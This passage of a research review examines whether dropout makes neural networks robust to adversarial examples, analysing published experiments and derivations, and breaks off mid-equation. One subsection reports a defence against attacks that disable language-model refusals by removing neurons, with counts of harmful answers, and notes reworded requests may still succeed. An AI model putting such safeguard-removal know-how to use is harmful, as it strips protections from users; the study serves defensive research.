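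Dropout does not obviously make a network less linear, and it may make it more linear. In *Maxout Networks*, Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) argue that dropout encourages maxout units to have large linear regions around the training inputs. Every subnetwork has to predict well, so each unit should respond similarly whichever of its inputs are missing. They saw these linear regions as an advantage because they make a single pass through the complete network a better approximation to the average over subnetworks. They wrote before Szegedy and colleagues' work appeared and did not consider attacks, but if the linear explanation is right, large linear regions help FGSM succeed.

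The randomness of dropout seems unlikely to help either. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has, on average, no effect on a weighted sum, so most noisy copies of an image are barely harder to classify than the original. They describe adversarial training as a search through the noisy copies for the hard ones. In practice, random changes to hundreds of pixels will never come close to producing the hardest copy.

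That argument is about noise added to pixels and applies only partly to dropout. Like pixel noise, dropout keeps the average of a weighted sum the same, but it changes the trained weights. Whether this makes the network more robust depends on which attacks it resists with the new weights.

### Dropout under an L∞ and an L2 budget

For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues work out the loss under the worst L∞ attack exactly. With labels $y = \pm 1$, it is

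$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\epsilon \|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\big)\Big),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reduces the margin of the correct answer by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. An attacker with an L2 budget reduces it by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ instead, where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Dropout in a linear model acts as a penalty on squared weights, so it limits how far an L2-bounded perturbation can move the output. The penalty usually reduces the sum of squares by spreading weight over more inputs. The effect of an L∞ attack depends on the sum of absolute weights, which stays at 1 when a weight of 1 is spread over ten equally good thermometers. But if the extra inputs are less informative than the first, the model needs more total weight, and an L∞ attacker can move the output further.

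The following numerical example is a new calculation, not a published result. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$. One feature equals $y$ exactly, and 100 weak features each have mean $0.2y$ and independent noise of variance 1. A linear model puts weight $a$ on the exact feature and $b$ on each weak one. Ordinary least squares chooses $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which gives zero error.

At a dropout rate of 0.5, the factor $q/(1-q)$ is 1, and the expected loss is

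$$(1 - a - 20b)^2 + 100b^2 + a^2 + 104b^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the average output. The second comes from the noise in the weak features. The last two are the dropout penalty, since the average squared value is 1 for the exact feature and 1.04 for each weak one. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $a \approx 0.252$ and $b \approx 0.0248$.

For $y = 1$, the average output is then $a + 20b \approx 0.748$. An L∞ attacker can lower it by $\epsilon(a + 100b) \approx 2.73\epsilon$, so a budget of about 0.27 reduces it to zero. An L2 attacker can lower it by only $\epsilon\sqrt{a^2 + 100b^2} \approx 0.354\epsilon$ and needs a budget of about 2.1 to reduce it to zero. The case $y = -1$ is symmetric. The table also includes results for a rate of 0.1.

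| Dropout rate | Weight on exact feature | Weight on each weak feature | Average output for y = 1 | L∞ budget that cancels it | L2 budget that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.662 | 0.0132 | 0.926 | 0.47 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.252 | 0.0248 | 0.748 | 0.27 | 2.11 |

The difference in error rates is also large, and which model does better depends on the norm. If the noise is Gaussian, an L∞ budget of 0.4 makes the model trained with dropout at rate 0.5 misclassify about 92% of inputs, while the least-squares model still classifies all of them correctly. With an L2 budget just above 1, the least-squares model misclassifies every input and the dropout model only about 6%.

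Real data rarely contain a perfect feature, and without one the contrast is milder. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, study a similar model in which the strong feature can disagree with the label, for instance 5% of the time. A classifier then has to use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy. They prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy once the L∞ budget is twice the average of a weak feature, because the attacker can then make every weak feature look like it came from the other class. Ordinary training produces this vulnerability even without dropout.

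With the same 5% disagreement in the example above, the L∞ budget that cancels the average output is already only 0.33 without dropout, and dropout at 0.5 lowers it to 0.25. The L2 budget rises from 1.61 to 2.13. Dropout still helps against the L2 attacker and hurts against the L∞ attacker, but both effects are much smaller than they were without the disagreement.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training, unlike dropout, makes the classifier rely on the strong feature. The classifier then has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs for any L∞ budget below 1.

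Other work on linear regression also finds that robustness differs between L2 and L∞ attacks. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022), as a model gets more features, the L2 norm of its weights falls but the L1 norm does not, and the model becomes more vulnerable to L∞ attacks but not to L2 attacks. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) points out that ridge regression is similar to adversarial training with an L2 budget. Since dropout in linear regression is a form of ridge penalty, we would expect it to give some protection against L2 attacks.

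How useful that protection is depends on whether L2 is a sensible budget. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that it is not for images. He found an MNIST 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2, while random noise that left another 4 recognisable had an L2 size of 4.8. An L2 budget large enough to allow the harmless noise is therefore also large enough to turn one digit into another. Under L∞, the noise measured 0.3, and the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. But he also describes all these budgets as tools for basic research, not models of real attacks.

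### The MNIST figures

The best-known numbers on the sceptical side come from Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on MNIST, which all used FGSM with a budget of 0.25. Each pixel can therefore change by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which is a lot, though people can still read the digits.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in its wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
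| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout, trained with random +0.25 or −0.25 on each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout, trained with uniform noise between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout, adversarially trained | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The row with twelve networks is relevant to dropout as a form of model averaging. Each network had its own starting weights, order of training examples and dropout masks. If the errors were specific to each network, averaging should have cancelled them. But the average misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack targeted all twelve networks together, and 87.9% when it targeted only one of them. Dropout's subnetworks share their weights, so they are probably even more alike than twelve networks trained separately.

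FGSM is a weak attack, and Goodfellow later acknowledged that attacks using more computation could break networks trained against it. The 17.9% error rate therefore understates the error a determined attacker could cause. The 89.4% rate is also an underestimate, but this only strengthens the sceptics' case.

### The missing comparison

These figures are often cited as evidence about dropout, but Goodfellow and colleagues call the 89.4% network simply a maxout network, without explicitly saying that it used dropout. It almost certainly did. Maxout was designed for use with dropout, and the original maxout network for this version of MNIST used dropout and had a clean error of 0.94%. Goodfellow and colleagues report the same clean error, before adversarial training, for a network that they describe as regularised with dropout.

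However, they don't report results for a matched network trained without dropout. The 89.4% error therefore shows that dropout isn't enough to protect a network, but not whether it helps a little. Without dropout, the error might have been 95% or 85%. The random-noise runs don't settle this, because they added noise rather than removing dropout.

The perturbation budget also makes a small effect hard to detect. When an attack succeeds on nearly 90% of images, most of them have probably been pushed so far past the point of error that a slightly more robust network would also misclassify them. A smaller budget, at which an ordinary network is right about half the time, would be a more sensitive test.

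They claimed only that dropout does not *significantly* reduce vulnerability. One of the random-noise runs lowered the error by 3.2 percentage points, and they still counted noise among the methods that fail. By that standard, a gain of a few points from dropout wouldn't contradict their claim.

Later statements were sometimes stronger. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by Goodfellow and five others, says that weight decay and dropout "generally do not provide a practical defense". In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow noted that many of the networks in the early work had used dropout, and concluded that it "does not seem to offer any adversarial robustness". These remarks are now mainly of historical interest. For dropout, Goodfellow relied in the lecture on the papers of 2013 and 2014 and added no new comparison, so the lecture can't support a stronger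 claim than the earlier "no significant reduction".

### Networks trained with and without dropout

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) compared networks trained with and without dropout in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, as a side experiment to their own defence. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 at several dropout rates, then switched dropout off and attacked the networks with FGSM. The network trained without dropout classified 89.8% of clean images correctly, 66.3% when the attack could change each pixel by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, and 56.4% when it could change each pixel by 2. The networks trained with dropout did about as well, but no better.

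This test avoids the problem with the MNIST figures, since budgets this small leave room for an improvement to show. Its weakness is that the network without dropout trained for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and the dropout networks for 250, with the learning rate reduced at different points. The longer training may have hidden either a benefit or a harm from dropout.

*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) also reports that adding dropout to normally trained networks did not significantly improve their robustness. The paper is mainly about adversarial training, where its conclusions about dropout are more favourable.

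The largest recent test, elShehaby and Matrawy's *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), studied neural networks that detect malicious network traffic rather than classify images. The attacker wants an intrusion to pass as harmless. They evaluated about 2,200 configurations with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 input features and three kinds of unit. They used three white-box attacks: FGSM; the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps; and PGD, which in their version is BIM from a random starting point.

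Attacks succeeded more often on networks with more layers, and much less often on networks with ReLU units than on those with two smoother kinds of unit. The success rate also rose as the number of features grew from 30 to 123, much as the linear explanation would predict, although some networks with 12 features were easier to attack than those with 30.

Dropout at a rate of 0.5 made little difference compared with no dropout. In the five-layer network it slightly lowered the attack success rate, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily. elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that dropout does not determine robustness to gradient-based attacks.

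The result is good evidence against a large effect at that rate, but overlapping intervals can't reliably rule out a small one. In the charts for the different kinds of unit, the intervals cover results from many depths, budgets and feature counts, which all strongly affect the results. If the dropout chart pools its results in the same way, its intervals would be wide even if dropout helped every network by the same small amount. Comparing each network with an otherwise identical one without dropout would remove most of that variation.

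elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the success of ReLU to gradient masking, since a ReLU unit with a negative input passes back a gradient of exactly zero. If they are right, some of the networks only look robust. All three attacks rely on gradients, so they cannot show how much of the measured robustness is real, with or without dropout.

Defenders of dropout can also object that the experiment on tables of traffic features used only one rate, 0.5. A benefit at 0.1 could easily disappear when half the units are switched off, because the network becomes less accurate in general. The experiment therefore can't exclude an effect at low rates on images, where some researchers report small gains. Dhillon and colleagues tried several rates on images and saw no benefit, but they used a single-step attack and unequal training, so they could have missed a gain of a point or two.

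## The view that light dropout in training gives a small gain

Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, found a small gain in robustness to FGSM at dropout rates far below the 0.5 that elShehaby and Matrawy tested. This is the most direct positive evidence for training-only dropout, and unlike Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST figures, it includes matched networks without dropout. But it comes from one tiny network and one set of handwritten digits.

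### A hundred networks at each rate

Sardar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 20 units to classify MNIST digits, applying dropout to the hidden layer. They trained 100 networks at each dropout rate and stopped each one when it reached 96% accuracy. They then attacked all 10,000 test images with FGSM at L∞ budgets of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. A network's robustness score is its average accuracy over these six budgets and the unaltered images.

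Sardar and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout rates between 0.035 and 0.05 scored significantly higher on robustness than networks trained without dropout. Robustness declined at higher rates. They call the gain small and say it may depend on the dataset and the training settings.

These rates are very light for a layer of 20 units. A rate of 0.05 removes one unit per pass on average, and none in 36% of passes. At 0.035, about half of all passes are the same as training without dropout. At 0.5, only about ten units remain to distinguish ten digits. The decline at higher rates may therefore reflect the network's small size, and a layer of 1,000 units might tolerate much higher rates. This experiment doesn't establish 0.05 as the right rate for a larger network.

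Sardar and colleagues present the gain as confirming earlier findings. They appear to mean the work of Wang and colleagues. That work concerns dropout kept on at test time, so it doesn't support a claim about training-only dropout.

### How far the gain can be trusted

The experiment shows that networks trained with light dropout resist FGSM a little better. But FGSM relies on the slope of the loss at the original image, and light dropout might only make that slope a slightly worse predictor of the loss further away. FGSM would then miss more errors even though just as many existed. Only a stronger attack such as PGD could show whether the networks are harder to fool.

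Including the unaltered images in the average probably has little effect. They make up one seventh of the score, so an extra 0.7 percentage points of clean accuracy would add only 0.1, and large differences in clean accuracy are unlikely because every network stopped at about the same accuracy. A bigger drawback is that the average hides where the gain occurs. A network that gained two points at one budget and lost one point at another would still have a higher average.

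Because of the stopping rule, the gain from light dropout can't come from those networks being much better classifiers in general. But a network trained with dropout probably takes longer to reach 96%. If so, either the dropout or the longer training could have caused the gain. Dhillon and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 has the same problem.

The study also tested many dropout rates, which makes a chance gain more likely. One of its correlations (0.08, with a p-value of 0.003) implies about 1,400 networks, and therefore about 13 dropout rates to compare with zero. If dropout had no effect, 13 independent two-sided tests at the 5% level would still have a 28% chance of producing at least one significant result in its favour. The tests are also not independent, because they all use the same 100 networks without dropout. If those networks happened to be slightly weak, several neighbouring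 rates would look good together. Training a new set of networks at rates of 0.05 and zero would check this and take little compute.

The small network's accuracy on training and test images differed by about 1% at most, so it barely overfitted, and the gain is unlikely to be a by-product of less overfitting. But Sardar and colleagues chose 20 hidden units partly because networks of about that size were the most robust among the widths they tried, from 10 to 30. The gain may not carry over to a wider network of the same design, let alone to a deep one.

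### Functional smearing

Sardar and colleagues also studied how dropout affects specialisation among hidden units. They suspected that a network would be harder to fool if its units specialised in different functions, as brain regions do. They call a unit functionally smeared if it helps to recognise many digits instead of one or a few.

To measure this, they treat the network as a channel that carries information from the true digit to the network's answer. The relay information of a set of hidden units is the information that passes through that set and not through the remaining units. Since 20 units form more than a million possible sets, Sardar and colleagues use a shortcut:

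1. Start with all 20 units.
2. Find the unit whose removal reduces the relay information least, remove it, and record the loss as that unit's score.
3. Repeat until no units are left.

They do this separately for each digit, which gives a table of 10 digits by 20 units. If one unit scores 0.9 for the digit 3 and almost 0 for the others, while another scores 0.3 for each of 3, 5 and 8, the second unit is more smeared.

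Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates, yet across all the networks, the less smeared ones were more robust. Light dropout thus seemed to improve robustness despite increasing smearing. Sardar and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for training methods that reduce smearing, and that dropout isn't one of them. In their earlier work, networks optimised by genetic algorithms were less smeared, but they know of no way to get the same effect from ordinary gradient-based training.

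The puzzle may arise because the correlation between smearing and robustness pools networks from every dropout rate. Heavier dropout raises smearing and also lowers robustness, so smeared networks would look less robust in the pooled data even if smearing had no effect. To test this, one could correlate smearing with robustness among the 100 networks trained at a single rate. If the correlation disappeared, the pooling would explain the puzzle.

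### The Hessian analysis

Sardar and colleagues then repeated the analysis for individual weights. They used the diagonal of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry for weight $w_i$ is

$$h_i = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2},$$

which measures how sharply the loss curves when that weight alone changes. If $h_i$ is close to zero, the weight can usually change a little without much effect.

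They computed these values on 100 random images of each digit, which gave ten lists of nearly 16,000 values per network. They then calculated how strongly the ten lists correlate with one another, a figure they call $H_c$. If the same weights matter for every digit, $H_c$ is high. If each digit depends on different weights, it is low. (Their methods section interprets a high $H_c$ the other way round, but the reading here, which their results section also uses, is the one that follows from the definition.)

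Dropout lowered $H_c$, so weights became more specialised while units became less so. Both can happen because one hidden unit may help with all ten digits even if each of its ten outgoing weights mostly affects one. Networks with specialised units were more robust, but networks with specialised weights were less robust, with a correlation of 0.42 between $H_c$ and the robustness score. $H_c$ was almost uncorrelated with smearing (0.08, as mentioned above).

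A correlation of 0.42 means that $H_c$ accounts for about 18% of the variation in robustness. The correlation also pools all the dropout rates, and heavy dropout lowers both $H_c$ and robustness, which alone would make them correlate. Sardar and colleagues consider the modularity of units a better predictor of robustness than $H_c$, but their p-values don't support this ranking. They report a p-value below $10^{-50}$ for $H_c$ and below $10^{-10}$ for smearing, and on the same networks a stronger correlation normally has a smaller p-value.

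### Plain dropout as a baseline

Most other comparisons come from papers that propose a replacement for dropout and include plain dropout as a baseline. These figures are useful because the researchers had little reason to favour plain dropout over no dropout, though they also had little reason to tune it carefully.

*Group-Wise Dynamic Dropout Based on Latent Semantic Variations* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed results. Its own method sorts a layer's features into groups of similar features, then drops features from the most crowded group at a rate of 0.1 and from nearly empty groups at rates approaching 0.9. The team trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes). They then ran white-box attacks on images that the network had classified correctly. The table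 shows the percentage of these images that the network still classified correctly. Each attack budget is the most that any pixel value could change (an L∞ limit), in approximate steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

| Images | Attack | Budget | No dropout | Plain dropout | Channel dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 8 | 36.35 | 31.43 | 38.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 16 | 11.95 | 5.85 | 9.93 |
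| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 32 | 2.13 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 5 | 34.13 | 30.02 | 39.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 8 | 7.56 | 2.11 | 9.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 5 | 34.13 | 30.02 | 39.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 8 | 8.98 | 2.54 | 11.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 1 | 40.02 | 40.56 | 40.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 2 | 24.16 | 24.51 | 23.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 4 | 14.72 | 15.00 | 14.15 |
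| CIFAR-100 | BIM | 1 | 23.47 | 24.29 | 24.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | BIM | 2 | 4.32 | 5.89 | 4.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 1 | 33.95 | 34.09 | 35.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 2 | 7.53 | 9.25 | 8.49 |

Plain dropout helped in every CIFAR-100 row, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and hurt in every Fashion-MNIST row, by 0.5 to 6.4 points. The rows for each dataset report attacks on the same networks, so their consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. Ke and colleagues give no spread between training runs for these scores, and a gain of half a point on about 7,500 images could come from the choice of images alone. The gain of 1.7 points is too large for that, but retraining the network might still change it. They also don't state the rate they used for plain dropout, so the figures can't show whether light dropout in particular helps.

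The iterative attacks were also weak. Each took ten steps, and each step was a tenth of the budget. PGD starts at a random point, so a run that starts on one side of the original image can't reach the opposite edge of the allowed range. That may be why PGD did less damage than BIM on CIFAR-100. On Fashion-MNIST, the two attacks had identical results at the smaller budget in all three columns, which is odd given PGD's random start and may be a copying error.

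Ke and colleagues' own dropout did far better than any of these, with 60% accuracy under the last attack in the table. But their network was trained without adversarial examples, and its accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-100 fell only from 75% to 66% as the attack budget quadrupled. A decline this slow is a common symptom of gradient masking. Ke and colleagues left the C&W attack for future work, so it's too early to conclude that choosing more cleverly which units to drop makes a network robust.

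### A stronger attack with an L2 budget

Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, used the C&W attack. They measured the average L2 size of the changes the attack needed to make a network choose a target class, so a larger average means a more robust network. They attacked single networks and also looked for changes that would fool eight similarly trained networks at once.

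| Images | Dropout rate | One network: no dropout | One network: dropout | Eight networks: no dropout | Eight networks: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.80 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

These results fit the case for light dropout, with harm at a rate of 0.5 and no change or a slight gain at 0.1. But the architecture or the images could equally explain the pattern, since the MNIST network was a small convolutional one and the other two were 28-layer residual networks. The gains are also not much larger than the rounding error. Ge and colleagues don't make clear whether dropout was off during these attacks, and they did leave it on when they tested accuracy.

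In the MNIST row, a dropout rate of 0.5 reduced the change an L2 attacker needed by 15%. This doesn't fit the linear theory, which predicts that dropout helps against such an attacker.

Ge and colleagues' own method, Random Spiking, replaces 20% of the outputs after the first convolutional layer with random values during training. It raised the CIFAR-10 figure for a single network from 0.17 to 0.32. They also found that networks trained with plain dropout and networks with no defence were generally the most vulnerable to transfer attacks of those they compared.

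### Flipover, and two comparisons that are missing

Liang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Flipover outperforms dropout in deep learning*, multiply the outputs of randomly chosen units by a negative number during training instead of setting them to zero. This disturbs the network much more than dropout at the same rate. Multiplying by −1 with probability 0.3 gives a factor with an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.84. Rescaling the factor to an average of 1 raises its variance to 5.25, which dropout reaches only at a rate of 0.84.

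They attacked their networks with FGSM at a budget of 0.25. A small MNIST network classified 5.5% of the attacked images correctly without regularisation and 49.8% with flipover at 0.3. If that gain persisted under a stronger attack, it would be evidence against the idea that only light noise helps. They also tried plain dropout at rates from 0 to 0.9, varying the training and test rates separately. The best combination for the MNIST network reached 35.0%, but it used a rate of 0.9 at test time, so it isn't evidence about dropout used only in training.

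Their result for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is more informative. The best combination in the whole search had no dropout in training and a rate of 0.3 at test time. It scored 23.14%, against 23.00% for the network without dropout, so no training-only rate they tried gained more than 0.14 points. However, the perturbation budget is about eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and results from a single step that large are weak evidence about small perturbations.

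Liang and colleagues also compared a small vision transformer, an image network built on the attention mechanism, with and without dropout at 0.1. Both versions scored 9.50% under attack, close to the roughly 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. With accuracy this low in both networks, the comparison could not reveal whether light dropout makes a difference.

Dropout did better against random noise, but the results were uneven. On the MNIST network, it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 61.5% under Gaussian noise and from 50.5% to 61.5% when 40% of the pixels turned black or white. On ResNet-18, it made almost no difference under Gaussian noise and lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 43.0% under Poisson noise, whose strength varies with pixel brightness.

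Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, compares dropout with a form of adversarial training, but only by their error rates on clean MNIST images. In his attack tests, he compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, and adversarial training cut the error from 22% to 4% on FGSM images with a perturbation size of 0.25 that were made for another network. He attacked no network trained with dropout, so the paper is not evidence for or against a small gain in robustness from light dropout.

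*AttentionDrop* (2025) proposes a new regulariser for transformers and reports 43.1% robust accuracy for plain dropout on CIFAR-10, under PGD at the standard budget of 8/255. Its results table has no row without dropout, so we can't tell whether dropout helped. The figure is also surprisingly high, because networks trained in the ordinary way usually score close to zero at that budget, and Mądry and colleagues needed adversarial training to reach 46%. Either the training included some other protection or the attack was weak, and in both cases the high accuracy would not be due to dropout.

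## What dropout changes inside a network

The gains reported for training-only dropout are small and uneven, so a convincing mechanism would make them easier to believe. Each proposed mechanism starts with something dropout changes inside a network, such as how much its units depend on one another, and relies on the assumption that this change makes the network harder to fool. The evidence for the internal changes is often good, but most of it comes from accuracy on unaltered inputs, and simple examples show that the same changes can leave a network just as vulnerable.

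### Co-adaptation and redundancy

Hinton and colleagues' argument that dropout reduces overfitting also suggests how it could make a network more robust. If each unit is useful without relying on specific other units, the network's answer depends on many separate pieces of evidence, and corrupting a few of them shouldn't change it.

Srivastava and colleagues compare dropout to sexual reproduction. In one theory, most advanced organisms reproduce sexually because mixing genes breaks up large sets of genes that only work together. They also compare co-adapted units to a conspiracy in which fifty people must all play their parts, which is less likely to cause havoc than ten conspiracies of five people each. If each person independently succeeds 95% of the time, the large conspiracy works 8% of the time and each small one 77%, so at least one of the ten is almost certain to work. But this calculation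 assumes that failures are independent, and an attacker looks for a single change to the input that disrupts many units at once.

The early evidence that dropout reduces co-adaptation was visual. Hinton and colleagues displayed 100 random first-layer features from an MNIST network trained with dropout and 100 from one trained without it. The dropout features looked like pen strokes, while the others were hard to interpret. They took this difference as confirmation that dropout reduces co-adaptation, but they judged the features by eye, and features that look simple may still depend on each other.

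Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, give a more exact account, using methods from statistical physics. A fixed "teacher" network labels random inputs, with some noise added to the labels, and a "student" network learns from them. In their main example the teacher has one hidden unit with weights $w^*$ and the student has two. They split the weights of each student unit into a useful part and a remainder:

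$$w_i = R_i\, w^* + \tilde{w}_i, \qquad \tilde{w}_i \cdot w^* = 0.$$

The remainder $\tilde{w}_i$ comes from noise in the labels, the inputs and the starting weights. The two remainders' effects on the output partly cancel if the remainders are unrelated, but add up if they are alike. Without dropout they become alike, because both units learn from the same noisy examples at every step. With a dropout rate of 0.32, both units train together on only 46% of steps, and only one trains on 44%. Dropout greatly reduced the correlation between the remainders. Each unit also received fewer updates and so became less aligned with the teacher, but the error on new inputs still fell.

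This suggests how dropout could help against an attacker, although Mori and Mignacco don't make the argument. Moving an input along $w^*$ changes the right answer, while moving it along the remainders changes only the student's answer. If both remainders have length 1, their sum has length 2 when they are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular, so an attacker would have 29% less effect in the irrelevant directions when they are perpendicular. Whether the student becomes more robust overall also depends on how much of the useful part it loses, and Mori and Mignacco measured error only on unaltered inputs.

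The benefit also depends heavily on label noise. For a learning rate of 1, their formula for the start of training gives a best dropout rate of about 0.09 with noise-free labels, 0.23 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.66 when it is 1. Mignacco and Mori (2025) found in a follow-up, *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, that the best schedule starts with no dropout and raises the rate once the units stop aligning quickly with the teacher. If the dependence on label noise carries over to image classifiers, the mechanism should have little effect on a dataset such as MNIST, where nearly all the labels are right.

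### Redundancy through copying

A network can also become redundant by copying its units. Srivastava and colleagues considered this a poor way to cope with dropout, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. But Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that dropout pushes networks towards something very similar to copying.

They study a network with one output and dropout on its last hidden layer. For squared error, dropout adds exactly this penalty to the average training loss:

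$$R_1 = \frac{q}{2n(1-q)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_j \big(a_j h_j(x_i)\big)^2,$$

where $h_j(x_i)$ is the output of hidden unit $j$ on example $i$ and $a_j$ is its outgoing weight. This is the ridge penalty from linear models, with hidden units in place of inputs. As with the ten thermometers, it is lowest when the units share the work equally on every example, which makes them copies.

Dropout can make the incoming weights of a network's units gather on a few shared directions, which Zhang and Xu call condensation. In one test, a two-layer network learned to imitate a network with a single hidden unit. Its units' weights settled on only two directions with dropout but showed no such pattern without it. Dropout also reduced the number of distinct directions in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

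Dropout could have both this effect and the one Mori and Mignacco describe, though the two may seem contradictory. Their two student units also share the teacher's direction, and dropout makes only the parts of the units outside that direction less alike.

Copying hidden units protects a network against losing some of them without making it harder to fool. If we replace a hidden unit that has an outgoing weight of 1 with ten exact copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.1, losing one copy removes a tenth of the contribution instead of all of it. But the new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, so the same adversarial perturbations fool it.

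In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested how well trained networks tolerate ablation, which means setting units to zero, by measuring the drop in accuracy. They trained MNIST networks at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some with true labels and some with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. All the networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels.

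Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because a network needs only enough copies of a unit to keep working at the dropout rate used in training. At a rate of 0.3, four copies of a unit are all dropped at once less than 1% of the time. If 70% of the units are then removed at random, all four are gone 24% of the time.

The networks with true labels tolerated ablation about equally well at all three dropout rates. Their tolerance therefore seems to depend more on having learned real patterns than on the dropout rate, although the comparison doesn't include networks trained without dropout. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks trained with batch normalization, a common step that rescales each unit's values during training, were also consistently more tolerant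 than those trained without it.

Overall accuracy after ablation can also hide damage to a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that accuracy on individual classes relies on specific units, even though each unit matters little to overall accuracy. A network could therefore seem highly redundant and still depend on a few units to recognise one kind of bird, for example.

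### Removed neurons in language models

A recent defence for language models illustrates the difference between lost units and altered inputs. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals often depend on a small number of neurons (units), which someone with the model's weights can disable. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to spread the refusal behaviour over many more neurons. They retrain the model with the most important neurons switched off throughout, and apply dropout to the others at a rate of 0.15 to stop refusal from concentrating in a new small group. After training, they switch all the neurons back on.

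They tested the models on 313 harmful requests, both with all neurons present and under several attacks that remove neurons. The table shows how many requests got a harmful answer, for two of the models and the most severe of these attacks.

| Model | Training | All neurons present | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 14 | 279 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard safety training | 0 | 245 |
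| Qwen2.5-7B | Distributed refusal | 0 | 9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-8B | Original | 0 | 221 |
| LLaMA-3.2-8B | Standard safety training | 1 | 142 |
| LLaMA-3.2-8B | Distributed refusal | 0 | 7 |

Standard safety training and distributed refusal did equally well on Qwen2.5-7B with all neurons present. After the attack removed neurons, the model with standard safety training gave 245 harmful answers, compared with 9 for the model with distributed refusal. A model's good behaviour on a set of inputs is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave when neurons are removed.

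The reverse is also true in principle, as the ten copied units show. Spreading refusal over thousands of neurons protects it against someone who deletes a few, but a reworded request reaches all the neurons, and they may all fail together if they respond to the same features of the wording. The comparisons in the table can't test this, because they change the network and keep the requests the same. They also don't separate the effect of dropout from the effect of switching off the most important neurons during training.

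### A penalty on hidden-layer derivatives

Another proposed mechanism is that dropout makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the hidden units, and therefore to small changes in the input. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, show the reduced sensitivity to hidden units with the same second-order expansion that gives the dropout penalty for logistic regression.

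Let $h$ be the outputs of one hidden layer, $F(h)$ the class scores that the rest of the network computes from them, and $\ell$ the loss. Dropout changes $h$ to $h + \delta$, where each $\delta_j$ averages zero and has variance $\frac{q}{1-q}h_j^2$. The expansion of the loss is

$$\ell(F(h+\delta)) - \ell(F(h)) \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j}\,\delta_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial h_j\, \partial h_k}\,\delta_j \delta_k.$$

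Averaged over masks, the first sum vanishes. So do the terms with $j \neq k$, because dropout switches units off independently. This leaves

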